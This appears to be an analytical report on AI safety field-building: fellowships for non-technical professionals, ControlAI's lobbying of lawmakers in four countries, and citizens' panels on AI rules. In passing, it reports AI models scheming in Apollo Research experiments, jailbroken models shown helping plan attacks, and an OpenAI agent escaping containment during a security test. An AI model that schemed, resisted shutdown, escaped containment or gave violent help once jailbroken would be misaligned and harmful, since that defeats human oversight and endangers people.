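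The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism runs a fellowship for reporters that is roughly similar to Horizon's for technical experts. It lasts a year, nine months of it in a newsroom such as Bloomberg, the Guardian or Time. *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants* (Roush, 2026) reported that fellows also take a ten-week course on AI and journalism and attend a week-long meeting near San Francisco. Stipends run from $60,000 to $80,000 for early-career fellows and from $90,000 to $110,000 for those with at least five years' experience in journalism or AI. Reporters who can't leave their jobs for a year can apply for grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for single projects, according to *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship applications* (Roush, 2026). The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme described by Manifund, serves video creators.

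In its call for applicants, Tarbell argued that journalists can lead public debate on AI, draw attention to policy proposals and hold AI companies to account. The call names host newsrooms but gives no figures on what earlier fellows went on to do. Because journalists sign their work, an outsider could fairly easily count how many former fellows still cover AI two years later, and check whether their articles explain technical claims more accurately than other articles in the same newspapers. A count of articles alone would prove little, since newspapers now cover AI heavily with or without Tarbell.

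PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) recruits researchers from other disciplines, most of them with doctorates, and pairs them with mentors in alignment. Its 2024 fellows worked for three months at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for AI safety researchers. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* lists twelve projects. Matthew Clarke, a biomedical researcher, studied how features inside a language model occur together, and Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, worked on a theory of how models learn.

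Six of the eight mentors who gave a rating scored the outcome at 7 out of 10 or higher. PIBBSS also describes several moves into AI safety as "counterfactual", meaning they would not have happened without the fellowship, but it bases this on its knowledge of the people involved. At least one fellow, Euan McLean, was not a newcomer and had already written *Big Picture AI Safety*. Despite the "social systems" in its name, PIBBSS does little for lawyers or economists. Most of the 2024 projects were mathematical or computational. The clearest exception was by Shaun Raviv, a journalist who spent the summer learning the subject to write about it for a general audience.

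### Why experienced professionals struggle to get in

A young programmer who finishes a BlueDot course has clear next steps. ARENA teaches the necessary engineering, SPAR offers part-time research with a mentor, and MATS offers a full-time version that often leads to a research job. A hospital manager who finishes the same course has no comparable series of programmes. The Lateral Workshop's organisers gave "get hired, somehow" as the step that follows BlueDot for operations staff.

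They set up Lateral to fill that gap. From 11 to 13 September 2026 it offered mid-career and senior professionals three days of talks, small discussions and private conversations with AI safety staff in Berkeley, followed by online check-ins. The organisers paid for travel, food and accommodation. They wanted applicants who had done well in their careers and could already explain why they worried about AI, perhaps because they had taken a BlueDot course or read LessWrong avidly. Those criteria make sense for a second step, but the programme doesn't help an experienced manager who finds the forums baffling.

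Lateral's organisers say the professionals they have spoken to usually have useful skills, but often can't tell what the field needs, know nobody in it and have little time to study. These professionals also find it hard to judge a young field whose employers have few of the usual signs of respectability. A mid-career applicant with a mortgage takes a larger financial risk than a student, and the field's insularity increases that risk. Someone with a one-in-five chance at each of ten employers will get at least one offer about 89% of the time if the employers judge independently. If all ten look for the same signs of belonging, the chance may be little higher than the one in five from a single application.

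Employers have reasons to be cautious. They usually want experienced people for posts where a mistake would do great damage, and a poor director can quickly ruin a small organisation. Strangers also take longer to vet. Lateral's organisers accept that this caution may be right for each employer even though it harms the field as a whole. They add that applicants often misjudge what they have to offer. An engineer may stress specialised technical skills of little use in AI safety and fail to mention ten years of managing difficult people.

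Applicants may also worry too much about vocabulary. In an online discussion of hiring, one employer wanted candidates to understand existential risk and the possibility that AI will develop very fast, but did not mind whether they knew the specialist term for the second idea, "takeoff speed". The employer also thought that AI safety groups had hired too much from within. This is one person's practice, and an interviewer who thinks jargon doesn't matter may still warm to a candidate who uses it.

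Job advertisements suggest that some organisations badly need people from outside the field. Apollo Research asked for a head of communications with seven or eight years of senior experience. Encode wanted a policy adviser who could write a letter and persuade twenty organisations, from religious groups to workers' rights advocates, to sign it. Few people who have spent their careers in AI safety could do either job. There are not many such posts, however, because an organisation needs only one chief operating officer, while a research team of thirty can take on another researcher whenever it has money and a mentor.

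The supply of junior researchers is growing quickly. Thomas-Walters cites a review by Weronika Żurek, who estimates that between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows will complete research programmes in 2026, about twice the field's estimated staff in 2025. Żurek thinks the real shortages are of senior mentors, experienced operators, grant-makers and people who can build up the field. If that is right, a programme that turns one experienced manager into a competent director may be worth more than one that trains ten researchers. Data on how long safety organisations take to fill their vacancies would test this fairly directly, but nobody has published any.

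Lateral is one of several attempts to make the move easier. LISA's *How can I make AI go well?* advertised an evening of short talks and speed networking in London, with priority for professionals who did not yet work in AI safety. Horizon's remote career accelerator offers money and contacts to mid-career people who need three to twelve months to move into AI policy, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). Lateral's case for short workshops rests on testimonials, largely from people who attended retreats early in their careers. One organiser thinks a student retreat brought him into the field three months sooner. A similar retreat might do much less for a fifty-year-old with a pension to lose. There are no published results from the September workshop.

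### Comparing participants with near misses

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation expert who is new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes that train people for the field or place them in it, including BlueDot, Horizon and PIBBSS. None had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who did not take part, or even a follow-up of its rejected applicants. Two had published the response rate for the survey their results came from, and one had published the full cost of each outcome. The audit did not cover Tarbell, Lateral or the community workshops, but their announcements and event pages contain no comparison either. The table shows what all these programmes report.

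| Programme | Attendance | Learning | Job changes | Later influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | Yes | Ratings of projects | Yes, loosely defined | No |
| AI Safety Awareness Project | Partly | No | Not an aim | No |
| AI Safety Zambia | No | No | No | No |
| Horizon | Yes | No | Yes | Examples only |
| Tarbell | Host newsrooms only | No | No | No |
| PIBBSS | Yes | Mentors' ratings of research | Individual cases | No |
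| Lateral | No | No | No | No |

Job changes are the easiest of these outcomes to over-interpret. Suppose an accountant takes a course and becomes finance director of a safety organisation. The course added someone to the field only if she would not have got the job without it and the organisation would not have found someone equally good. Surveys of participants cannot establish the second condition, because participants don't know who else applied. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied.

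For the first condition, Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. Suppose a programme scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with 80 or more. People who scored 79 and 81 are nearly alike, but only those with 81 took part. If 60% of those just above the cutoff work on AI safety eighteen months later, compared with 45% of those just below it, the programme probably accounts for most of the difference. This method largely avoids the usual problem with rejected applicants.

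The method works best if small differences in score mean little, and some evidence suggests this is the case. When a senior researcher reassessed 60 junior researchers, the average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings shifted with a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The study would also be cheap, because programmes already have the scores and anyone can look up most people's jobs online, although applicants should first agree to this use of their data. The main difficulty is sample size. With 20 people on each side of the line, a gap of 15 percentage points could easily be luck, so most programmes would have to pool their results.

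Some programme staff doubt that a comparison would measure what they care about. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to the audit that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety sooner, and that its most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. That is a long wait for someone who expects human-level AI within a few years. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had made detailed internal studies of MATS, which it has not published. A commenter from ML4Good, which runs training camps, objected that the best three participants in a group of fifteen may achieve more than the other twelve combined, and that no applicant who narrowly missed admission resembles those three.

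Thomas-Walters answered that a study of past applicants would not delay or change any programme, and that researchers can measure both whether people find a job and how soon. The strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. MATS's own survey is consistent with this, since 30% of its alumni would have taken part without a stipend. ML4Good has since published its own assessment, which includes a response rate and full costs, and intends to add a comparison group for its next intake.

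A lottery would be easier for community workshops to adopt than for the fellowships, because workshops do not need to choose the best applicants. When a session has more sign-ups than seats, a library could draw names for the seats, offer everyone else a place a month later, and test both groups' understanding before the second session. This would need more people than signed up in San Diego, but an online session that attracts 121 people could supply enough to detect a large difference.

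## ControlAI's briefings of lawmakers

AI safety advocates' contact with lawmakers is better documented than their contact with any other non-technical profession. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, began meeting British parliamentarians in late 2024 and has since expanded to the United States, Canada and Germany. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work in the British Parliament, has written two detailed accounts of the meetings. Almost all the figures on the briefings come from ControlAI or people who work with it.

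### From a cold email to a signature

García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* covers meetings between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, but this was slow, so the team wrote to politicians it had never met. When politicians did not reply, the team kept writing, assuming that busy offices lose track of emails, and a few thanked García Martínez for the reminders. Those who agreed to meet got a 45-minute briefing, usually from two advisers.

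The advisers start with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023, which calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The advisers then show the list of signatories, which includes the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. When the warning comes from people who build the technology, a politician is more likely to wonder what worries them. A politician will immediately ask an unknown campaigner how extinction could happen, before hearing anything that would make the answer plausible. *AI Safety Briefing*, a handout for members of Congress, also quotes the statement near the top.

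The statement does not explain how AI could cause extinction or how likely that is. The signatories' names give a politician a reason to listen, but the advisers still have to make the argument. They explain that developers grow AI systems instead of building them line by line, and that companies are making agents as well as tools. They describe experiments by Apollo Research in which AI models schemed. They replace terms such as "AGI" and "jailbreaking" with plain explanations so that politicians need less background knowledge to follow. They keep the argument simple enough for a politician to repeat, because constituents and colleagues will ask why she signed.

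Another argument is based on a comparison with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which their makers must show to be safe before the public uses them. The comparison is a good reason to require testing. But while an engineer can calculate how much weight a bridge will hold, nobody has an accepted way to measure how close an AI system is to escaping human control. A law that required developers to prove safety first might therefore amount to a ban.

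At the end of the meeting, the advisers ask the politician to support ControlAI's campaign statement publicly and to suggest a colleague who might be interested. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the advisers learned to discuss next steps earlier after one parliamentarian interrupted to ask "what can I do about it?" They also learned to distrust early advice. Like the experts in Alfour's account, the first staffers and MPs who saw the statement all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

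### What lawmakers knew

In the 2025 account, García Martínez estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had used a chatbot for simple tasks, such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more but had little time to learn. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom mainly deal with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Several politicians and staff said technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits.

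Some parliamentarians were missing the first step in the argument for AI risk because they assumed that engineers program everything an AI system does. García Martínez reports that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that nobody programs a system to deceive people or resist shutdown. Some also thought a system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme.

Similar stories come from Washington. García Martínez quotes a lobbyist who writes as Mass_Driver. In February 2025, Mass_Driver met a member of Congress who did not know that people cannot simply look inside a language model and read how it works. Two months later, a district office director asked Mass_Driver for material explaining what a data centre is.

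These are the impressions of advocates, who did not test anyone's knowledge. The 80–85% figure also covers only people who accepted a meeting. Politicians who already knew the subject may have declined a basic briefing, which would make Parliament as a whole better informed than this group. But those who accepted may have been unusually curious, which would make Parliament as a whole less informed than they were.

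### The figures for four countries

By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had met supported its campaign. According to founder Andrea Miotti's (2026) summary of the group's impact report, which covers December 2024 to January 2026, the campaign had more than 110 British supporters by the end of that period. About half of the British lawmakers ControlAI briefed went on to support the campaign, and the House of Lords had held two debates on superintelligence and extinction. By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers across all four countries, as well as more than 90 US congressional offices.

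lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, gives a later British count and the clearest American figures. ControlAI reports separately on Canada, and ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the group's home page, gives the newest totals.

| Country | Lawmakers briefed | Public supporters |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | More than 150 | 125 on 5 May 2026 |
| United States | 18 members of Congress by May 2026, plus staff at more than 90 offices | No figure published |
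| Canada | More than 120 | More than 30 |
| Germany | No separate figure published | No figure published |

ControlAI says on its home page that it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the four countries. The British, American and Canadian figures in the table add up to about 290. The remaining 110 or more may come from Germany and from recent briefings elsewhere, or the total may include American staff, who are not lawmakers. ControlAI's American page gives a combined figure of over 100 for "members of Congress and staff".

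Canada is the best evidence that the method works outside Britain. One adviser, a former AI researcher, briefed more than a quarter of the Canadian Parliament in about nine months. According to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*, the supporters include Conservatives, senators and a Bloc Québécois MP who signed on behalf of the party's MPs. The Canadian total therefore depends on whether ControlAI counts the Bloc signature once or once for each of the party's MPs.

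The German campaign is at an earlier stage. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Germany still contains a sentence about what Canada should negotiate, apparently left over from the Canadian version. *Sichere KI-Entwicklung* (2026), an entry in the Bundestag's lobbying register, lists the group's aim as safety standards and oversight for advanced AI, which is much milder than the prohibition it asks for in public.

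### Testing the success rate

The rate of one in two, or 48.5% in lgonza's more exact figure, excludes politicians who already supported the campaign when the meeting began and those who signed without a meeting. This is a fair way to calculate the rate. Dividing all 125 supporters by the number of meetings would have produced a much higher one.

It also suggests that meetings did not win over many of the supporters. ControlAI had held just over 160 British meetings by May 2026. Even if each had been with a different politician, a rate of 48.5% would yield about 78 supporters. The other 47 or so probably signed by email or before their meeting. lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents, so many of the rest may have followed a colleague or already been worried about AI.

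The share of briefed politicians who signed rose from one in three to one in two. If about 23 of the first 70 signed, and 63 of the first 126, then about 40 signatures came after May 2025. Either about 70% of the newly briefed politicians signed, or some of the first group changed their minds later. García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to get, and that after 40 or 50, existing supporters made introductions and their names reassured others. This account fits both explanations. It is a normal way for a political campaign to grow, but it makes later signatures weaker evidence that the argument persuaded the signers.

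García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster", but the campaign was gaining signatures more slowly than before. It grew from a few dozen supporters in May 2025 to 100 in December, or roughly ten a month, then added only about 25 in the next five months. The home page still lists the total as "over 125". ControlAI may have run out of easily persuaded politicians, or it may have spent its time asking existing supporters to do more.

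ControlAI has not published how many politicians it invited, so outsiders cannot calculate what share ignored it or refused. lgonza puts the 125 supporters at 8.9% of all parliamentarians, which implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the size of Westminster alone. But 32 of the 125 sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures and cannot vote on a bill at Westminster. The other 93 are split almost equally between the two houses, so about 7% of MPs had signed.

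ControlAI's advisers have briefed the Prime Minister's office, but they mostly meet backbenchers and peers, few of whom hold government posts. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between ministers and ControlAI.

lgonza also compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and judged it among the fastest. The closest match, Zero Hour, took five and a half years to win 246 parliamentarians for a climate and nature bill, or about 45 a year, while ControlAI gained 125 in 16 months. (García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, which would make it 20.) The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in a year, almost twice as many as ControlAI has. But it had a sympathetic press and a popular cause, and ControlAI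 started with neither.

The comparison is useful for judging speed, but it does not support lgonza's conclusion that ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk, because the post never estimates how much a signature reduces that risk. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped found, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclose this and invite criticism.

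### What a signature means

The British campaign statement begins by saying that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It then praises specialised AI but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It ends by asking the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

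A politician could sign this without expecting AI to threaten human survival, since the sentence about extinction only reports what other people have said. The request is also easy to accept because it names no bill and commits nobody to a vote. A Labour MP could present it as support for the government's own promise, and a Conservative could use it to criticize Labour for breaking it. lgonza nevertheless classes it as a demanding request, and signing did carry some risk of ridicule, particularly for the first few people.

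ControlAI's demands have changed since many supporters signed. When García Martínez posted the 2025 account on LessWrong (leticiagarcia, 2025), the policy proposals were an independent regulator and a licensing system. Developers would need a licence to train any model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the regulator's powers would include prohibiting superintelligence. By 2026 the main demand was a prohibition on superintelligence. The home page displays ControlAI's British supporters beneath that demand, so a reader could easily conclude that 125 lawmakers had endorsed a ban.

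*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September to ask for a ban on superintelligence. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. If all of them had signed the earlier statement, about three-quarters of ControlAI's supporters at Westminster accepted the stronger demand. The true share is probably lower, because some may have signed only the letter.

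The letter is also the best available evidence that support lasted, because ControlAI has not published a follow-up of its supporters. Elections will remove some of them from office even if their views don't change, and Scotland and Wales voted two days after the count of 125. As a warning, lgonza cites another campaign, the Conservative Environment Network, which had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 general election.

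Some supporters have done more than sign. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, worked with ControlAI on an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment could put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time. In September, Sobel introduced a bill ControlAI had drafted to ban superintelligence. The government does not support the bill. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that such bills have little chance of becoming law without government backing, and that MPs often propose them to raise awareness.

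### Objections from lawmakers and critics

Some parliamentarians suspect that company heads talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful and attract investors. The advisers reply that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees risked losing millions of dollars in shares by speaking out. This is a good answer to the charge of hype, but it doesn't show that the warnings are correct, since sincere people can be mistaken.

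Others had tried AI and were unimpressed. One staffer said that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and that even those weren't very good. García Martínez responds to such doubts with examples of worrying behaviour by real systems, and jokes that a robot doing a backflip convinces people better than any polished pitch.

One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous, because "that is what boards are for!" The advisers suggest asking whether boards always prevent harm. Almost everyone will concede that they don't, but a board that fails to stop an accounting fraud might still refuse to build a machine that could kill its own members. A stronger answer would explain why directors might not recognise the danger in time, or might expect a competitor to go ahead anyway.

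A more despairing objection was that governments can't even remove videos of suicides from the internet, so they have no hope of controlling superintelligence. García Martínez uses this to argue for acting before anyone releases the technology. The argument supports prevention, but a politician may still doubt that a state that struggles to regulate websites could enforce a worldwide ban.

China also comes up in the briefings. García Martínez's reply is roughly that racing to build something nobody understands is neither desirable nor inevitable. A lawmaker who accepts that will still want to know how Britain or Canada could be sure that China had stopped racing. ControlAI's Canadian statement proposes an international "trust but verify" regime, which is the right kind of answer, but most of the difficulty is in working out how to verify compliance.

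Readers on LessWrong raised doubts about the method. One argued that if a small group can win over legislators by frightening them, lobbyists who offer rewards will win over more. Another replied that this would require parliamentarians to follow whoever reached them first. The first reader has a point about the order of the briefing, since a politician who signs mainly because of the names on a list might be just as impressed by a list of eminent people who disagree. ControlAI could test for this by asking supporters to explain the argument in their own words some months later.

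A third reader thought politicians would not spend time on AI unless constituents demanded it. ControlAI has partly addressed this concern with an online tool for writing to representatives, which American users alone have used to send more than 195,000 messages.

### Company briefings, a demonstration and a roundtable

ControlAI was one of many groups explaining AI to legislators in 2026. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic separately briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on new models that were good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The companies know their systems better than campaigners do. But the sessions were classified, so outsiders couldn't check what the companies left out, and both companies have an interest in how Congress regulates them.

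Members of the same committee also watched a demonstration of how jailbroken models, which people had manipulated to bypass their safety restrictions, could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called what he saw "very scary" and said that AI needed guardrails. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said Congress was "light years behind". Both spoke to reporters straight afterwards, so their reactions don't show whether the impression lasted.

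The demonstration concerned misuse by people, a danger that takes few steps to understand, so Pfluger didn't need an explanation of instrumental convergence. A legislator could leave determined to stop chatbots from helping murderers without having considered that an AI system might act against everyone's wishes.

A House Oversight subcommittee held a broader discussion on 16 April with company executives, academics and other experts. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report reproduced by Rep. Dave Min's office, describes members asking about chatbots handling government data, sexual deepfakes, the war with Iran, energy use and how their districts could attract AI companies. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, did not think AI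 would kill us but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

Crane heard experts disagree, which is an advantage over a private meeting with two advisers from the same campaign, but the discussion covered so many subjects that it left little time for each. ControlAI's briefings allow more depth, with 45 minutes on one argument, and end with a specific request.

Universities offer longer training. Stanford, for example, has run AI boot camps since 2022 that suit congressional staff, who filter information for members. García Martínez also values meetings with staff, who ask more questions than politicians do and more readily admit what they haven't understood. Neither ControlAI nor any other organiser of these sessions has published a test of what legislators learned.

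### Who gets the credit

The case for crediting ControlAI is strongest where its role is documented. It drafted Sobel's bill and helped with the amendment, and probably neither would exist in its present form without the group.

ControlAI's role in the Lords debates is less clear. Miotti writes that ControlAI "led to" them, and it certainly had supporters in the chamber. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the peer Luciana Berger as leading the effort in London through ControlAI. But Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) records that one peer who called for a ban closely matching ControlAI's proposals had first spoken about the subject in the Lords as a hereditary peer in their twenties, after reading a book called *The Silicon Idol*. ControlAI may have given this peer an occasion to speak and a specific demand,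 but it did not create their concern.

Miotti's claim that ControlAI's work led to Canada's hearings is similarly hard to verify. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #24 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* confirms that Miotti testified, alongside the head of a Canadian AI safety group and two other witnesses, but it doesn't show whether the committee would have held the hearing without ControlAI's work.

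On 30 November 2026, Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Eleven weeks earlier, the letter from MPs and peers had asked Burnham to use the same presidency to pursue an international agreement. The timing is consistent with the letter having influenced him.

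The content fits less well, because the letter asked for a ban on superintelligence, which the government had declined to support and which the compact does not include. ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office by February 2026, but that was before Burnham took office. Burnham also warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, a subject that had been in the news all month. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) attributes the growing alarm in November to a report that AI had greatly accelerated Anthropic's research. The letter may have helped put the G20 on the agenda, but an adviser looking for an international forum would have thought of the G20 without ControlAI.

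American legislation has even more possible causes. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped containment during a security test and triggered a hack of the company Hugging Face. Within days, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let officials order companies to shut down dangerous models, and a bipartisan group proposed mandatory security audits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

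The incident probably explains the timing but not everything, since Senator Mark Warner had proposed government testing of powerful models before OpenAI's disclosure. Lieu had signed the 2023 extinction statement two years before ControlAI started work in Washington, so a ControlAI briefing is unlikely to be the source of his interest. lgonza believes that no other sitting legislator in the world had signed such a statement when the British campaign began.

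A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar is closer to what ControlAI wants. It would ban superintelligence and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. ControlAI had been asking Congress for a ban since mid-2025. But Sanders had also proposed a moratorium on data centres, which ControlAI does not support, so he was evidently not just taking its advice.

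*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December there were three serious bills to set up a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require a licence to release an advanced model, a requirement similar to ControlAI's 2025 proposals. The similarity may not reflect ControlAI's influence, since licensing is an old idea in regulation and the bills followed an election in which voters put AI on the agenda, according to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026).

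Briefings may matter most after an AI incident, because a legislator who already understands loss of control can recognise an escaped agent as an example of it and propose a law while the story is still in the news. ControlAI knows which 18 members of Congress it had briefed by May, so it could check whether they were much more likely than similar colleagues to sponsor one of the July bills. If they were, the briefings might have prepared them, or they might have accepted a briefing because they were already interested.

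ControlAI could run a better test in Germany, where in March it had one adviser, who could not approach all 630 members of the Bundestag at once. The adviser could choose at random which members to approach first, then count how many members of each group raised loss of control in a speech or written question over the next six months. Members who refused to meet would still have to be counted in the first group, to avoid self-selection. The comparison would understate the effect because members who attended a briefing would talk to colleagues in the second group, but it would be much better evidence than a list of supporters.

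## Citizens' panels and public input into AI rules

A citizens' panel gives members of the public several days to study an issue and question experts, and lets them reach their own conclusions. ControlAI's advisers, by contrast, spend 45 minutes presenting one argument to a legislator and then ask them to sign. Panels are meant to find out what people would want if they had time to study an issue, which an ordinary opinion poll cannot show.

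Citizens' panels are also called citizens' assemblies or mini-publics. DemocracyNext, which promotes them, counts more than 1,000 worldwide on all subjects. Ireland held panels on same-sex marriage and abortion before its referendums on both. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) lists Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen among the cities with permanent panels. Belgium convened a panel on AI in February 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. The Innovation in Politics Institute called it the EU's first citizens' assembly on the subject.

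### How a panel works

In November 2025, EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva held a citizens' panel on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes each step of the process.

1. **Invitation.** The Federal Statistical Office drew 7,000 addresses at random. Each received a letter with a questionnaire about AI. 734 people answered it, and 177 of them offered to give up two weekends.
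2. **Lottery.** The organisers drew 40 of the volunteers by lot.
3. **Briefing.** On the first day, an EPFL professor explained how AI developed, how it works and how much data, computing power and energy it needs. Two members of the national parliament, from different parties, then discussed regulation and data security.
4. **Questions to experts.** Further talks followed on the second day, each with time for questions. The participants then worked out in groups which points mattered most.
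5. **Deliberation.** Small groups proposed issues for the panel to tackle. The whole panel sorted these into eight clusters, then chose five.
6. **Recommendations.** Five groups drafted proposals. The panel debated them, voted where it disagreed and edited the final text together on a large screen.

The lottery was weighted to give volunteers from under-represented groups a better chance of a place. People with a university education made up 44% of those who answered the questionnaire and 49% of the volunteers, but 37.5% of the panel. Weighting can only correct for traits that the organisers measured. It cannot show what the other 6,266 households thought, and people who volunteer for four days of discussion about AI are probably more interested in it than their neighbours. The panel's members were also regular voters.

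By the organisers' count, the panel made 20 proposals. They included a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a task force on cybercrime, and more money for sports clubs and theatres to keep people meeting in person. No public authority had promised to respond. EPFL published the proposals as a basis for political debate and said it would look for ways to use them in later initiatives.

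One proposal called for lasting funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example recipient. EPFL had organised the panel, helped to pay for it and supplied the main lecturer. This doesn't prove that EPFL steered the result, because 57% of the people surveyed beforehand already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. Participants also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but this is weak evidence about the content of the briefing, since people new to a subject would struggle to notice what a lecturer had left out.

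### A county's rules for its own AI

In spring 2026, Snohomish County, in the American state of Washington, asked a panel of residents the narrower question of how the county government should use AI. Reporters had found that local officials in the state were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) gives the fullest account of the panel, though the radio station had helped to prompt the panel and the station's reporter spoke to the participants.

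According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, the assembly's organisers posted 15,000 letters and hand-delivered about 250 more to social services and care providers to reach people without a permanent address. Participants received $500 and childcare for about 40 hours' work. They heard from academics, company heads and a former prime minister of Norway, and acted out scenes such as a heart-attack patient calling an obtuse AI operator.

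Accounts of the panel's size differ. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* describes 40 people starting work in May, and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* also gives 40, but KNKX counted 29. The lower number fits the voting on the last weekend, when one recommendation got 79%. That would be 23 votes out of 29, and no whole number of votes out of 40 comes to 79%. If 40 people began, more than a quarter had left by the end, and the panel may have been less representative than the group chosen by lottery.

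A recommendation needed 80% of the vote to pass, and 35 did. The panel wanted staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents, people to make all final decisions, and residents to have legal recourse if their data leaks. It also proposed an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees. A recommendation that the county use AI as a tool for its employees and not to replace whole departments got 79% and failed by one vote.

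With a panel this small, chance can decide whether a proposal reaches the 80% mark. Suppose 85% of the county's residents would support a proposal after the same three weekends. If 29 of them voted independently, it would still fall short about a quarter of the time. The final report also listed proposals that got between 50% and 80%, which reduced this problem.

The county council had agreed in advance to receive the recommendations and respond to them, and it formally recognised the panel's work in July (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*). That is more than the Swiss panel was offered, but recognition doesn't change any rules, and council members had said only that they would consider putting the recommendations into law.

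### Public input into company rules

AI companies have tried cheaper methods that reach more people. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 American adults to help write a "constitution", a list of principles that Anthropic uses to train a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants used a website to submit statements and vote on each other's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

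*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues had tried to avoid that. Their software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, and they scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. Suppose two-thirds of participants belong to the first group. If 90% of that group and 30% of the other agree with a statement, it has 70% support overall but scores only 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The cutoff was about 0.72, so a statement needed strong support in both groups. This protects a large minority that votes as a bloc, but it does little for a small one, such as people with a rare disability, who would be outnumbered in either group.

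The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public one put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The model trained on the public constitution did about as well as the other at language and mathematics, and showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The experiment showed that public input can change how a model behaves, although the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

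The exercise behind the "public" constitution did little to test deliberation, because participants had no experts to question and held no discussion. The researchers also excluded anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor talked about it with friends or family, because an earlier pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter left out the people who most need outreach. The researchers recommend more teaching for communities that know little about AI.

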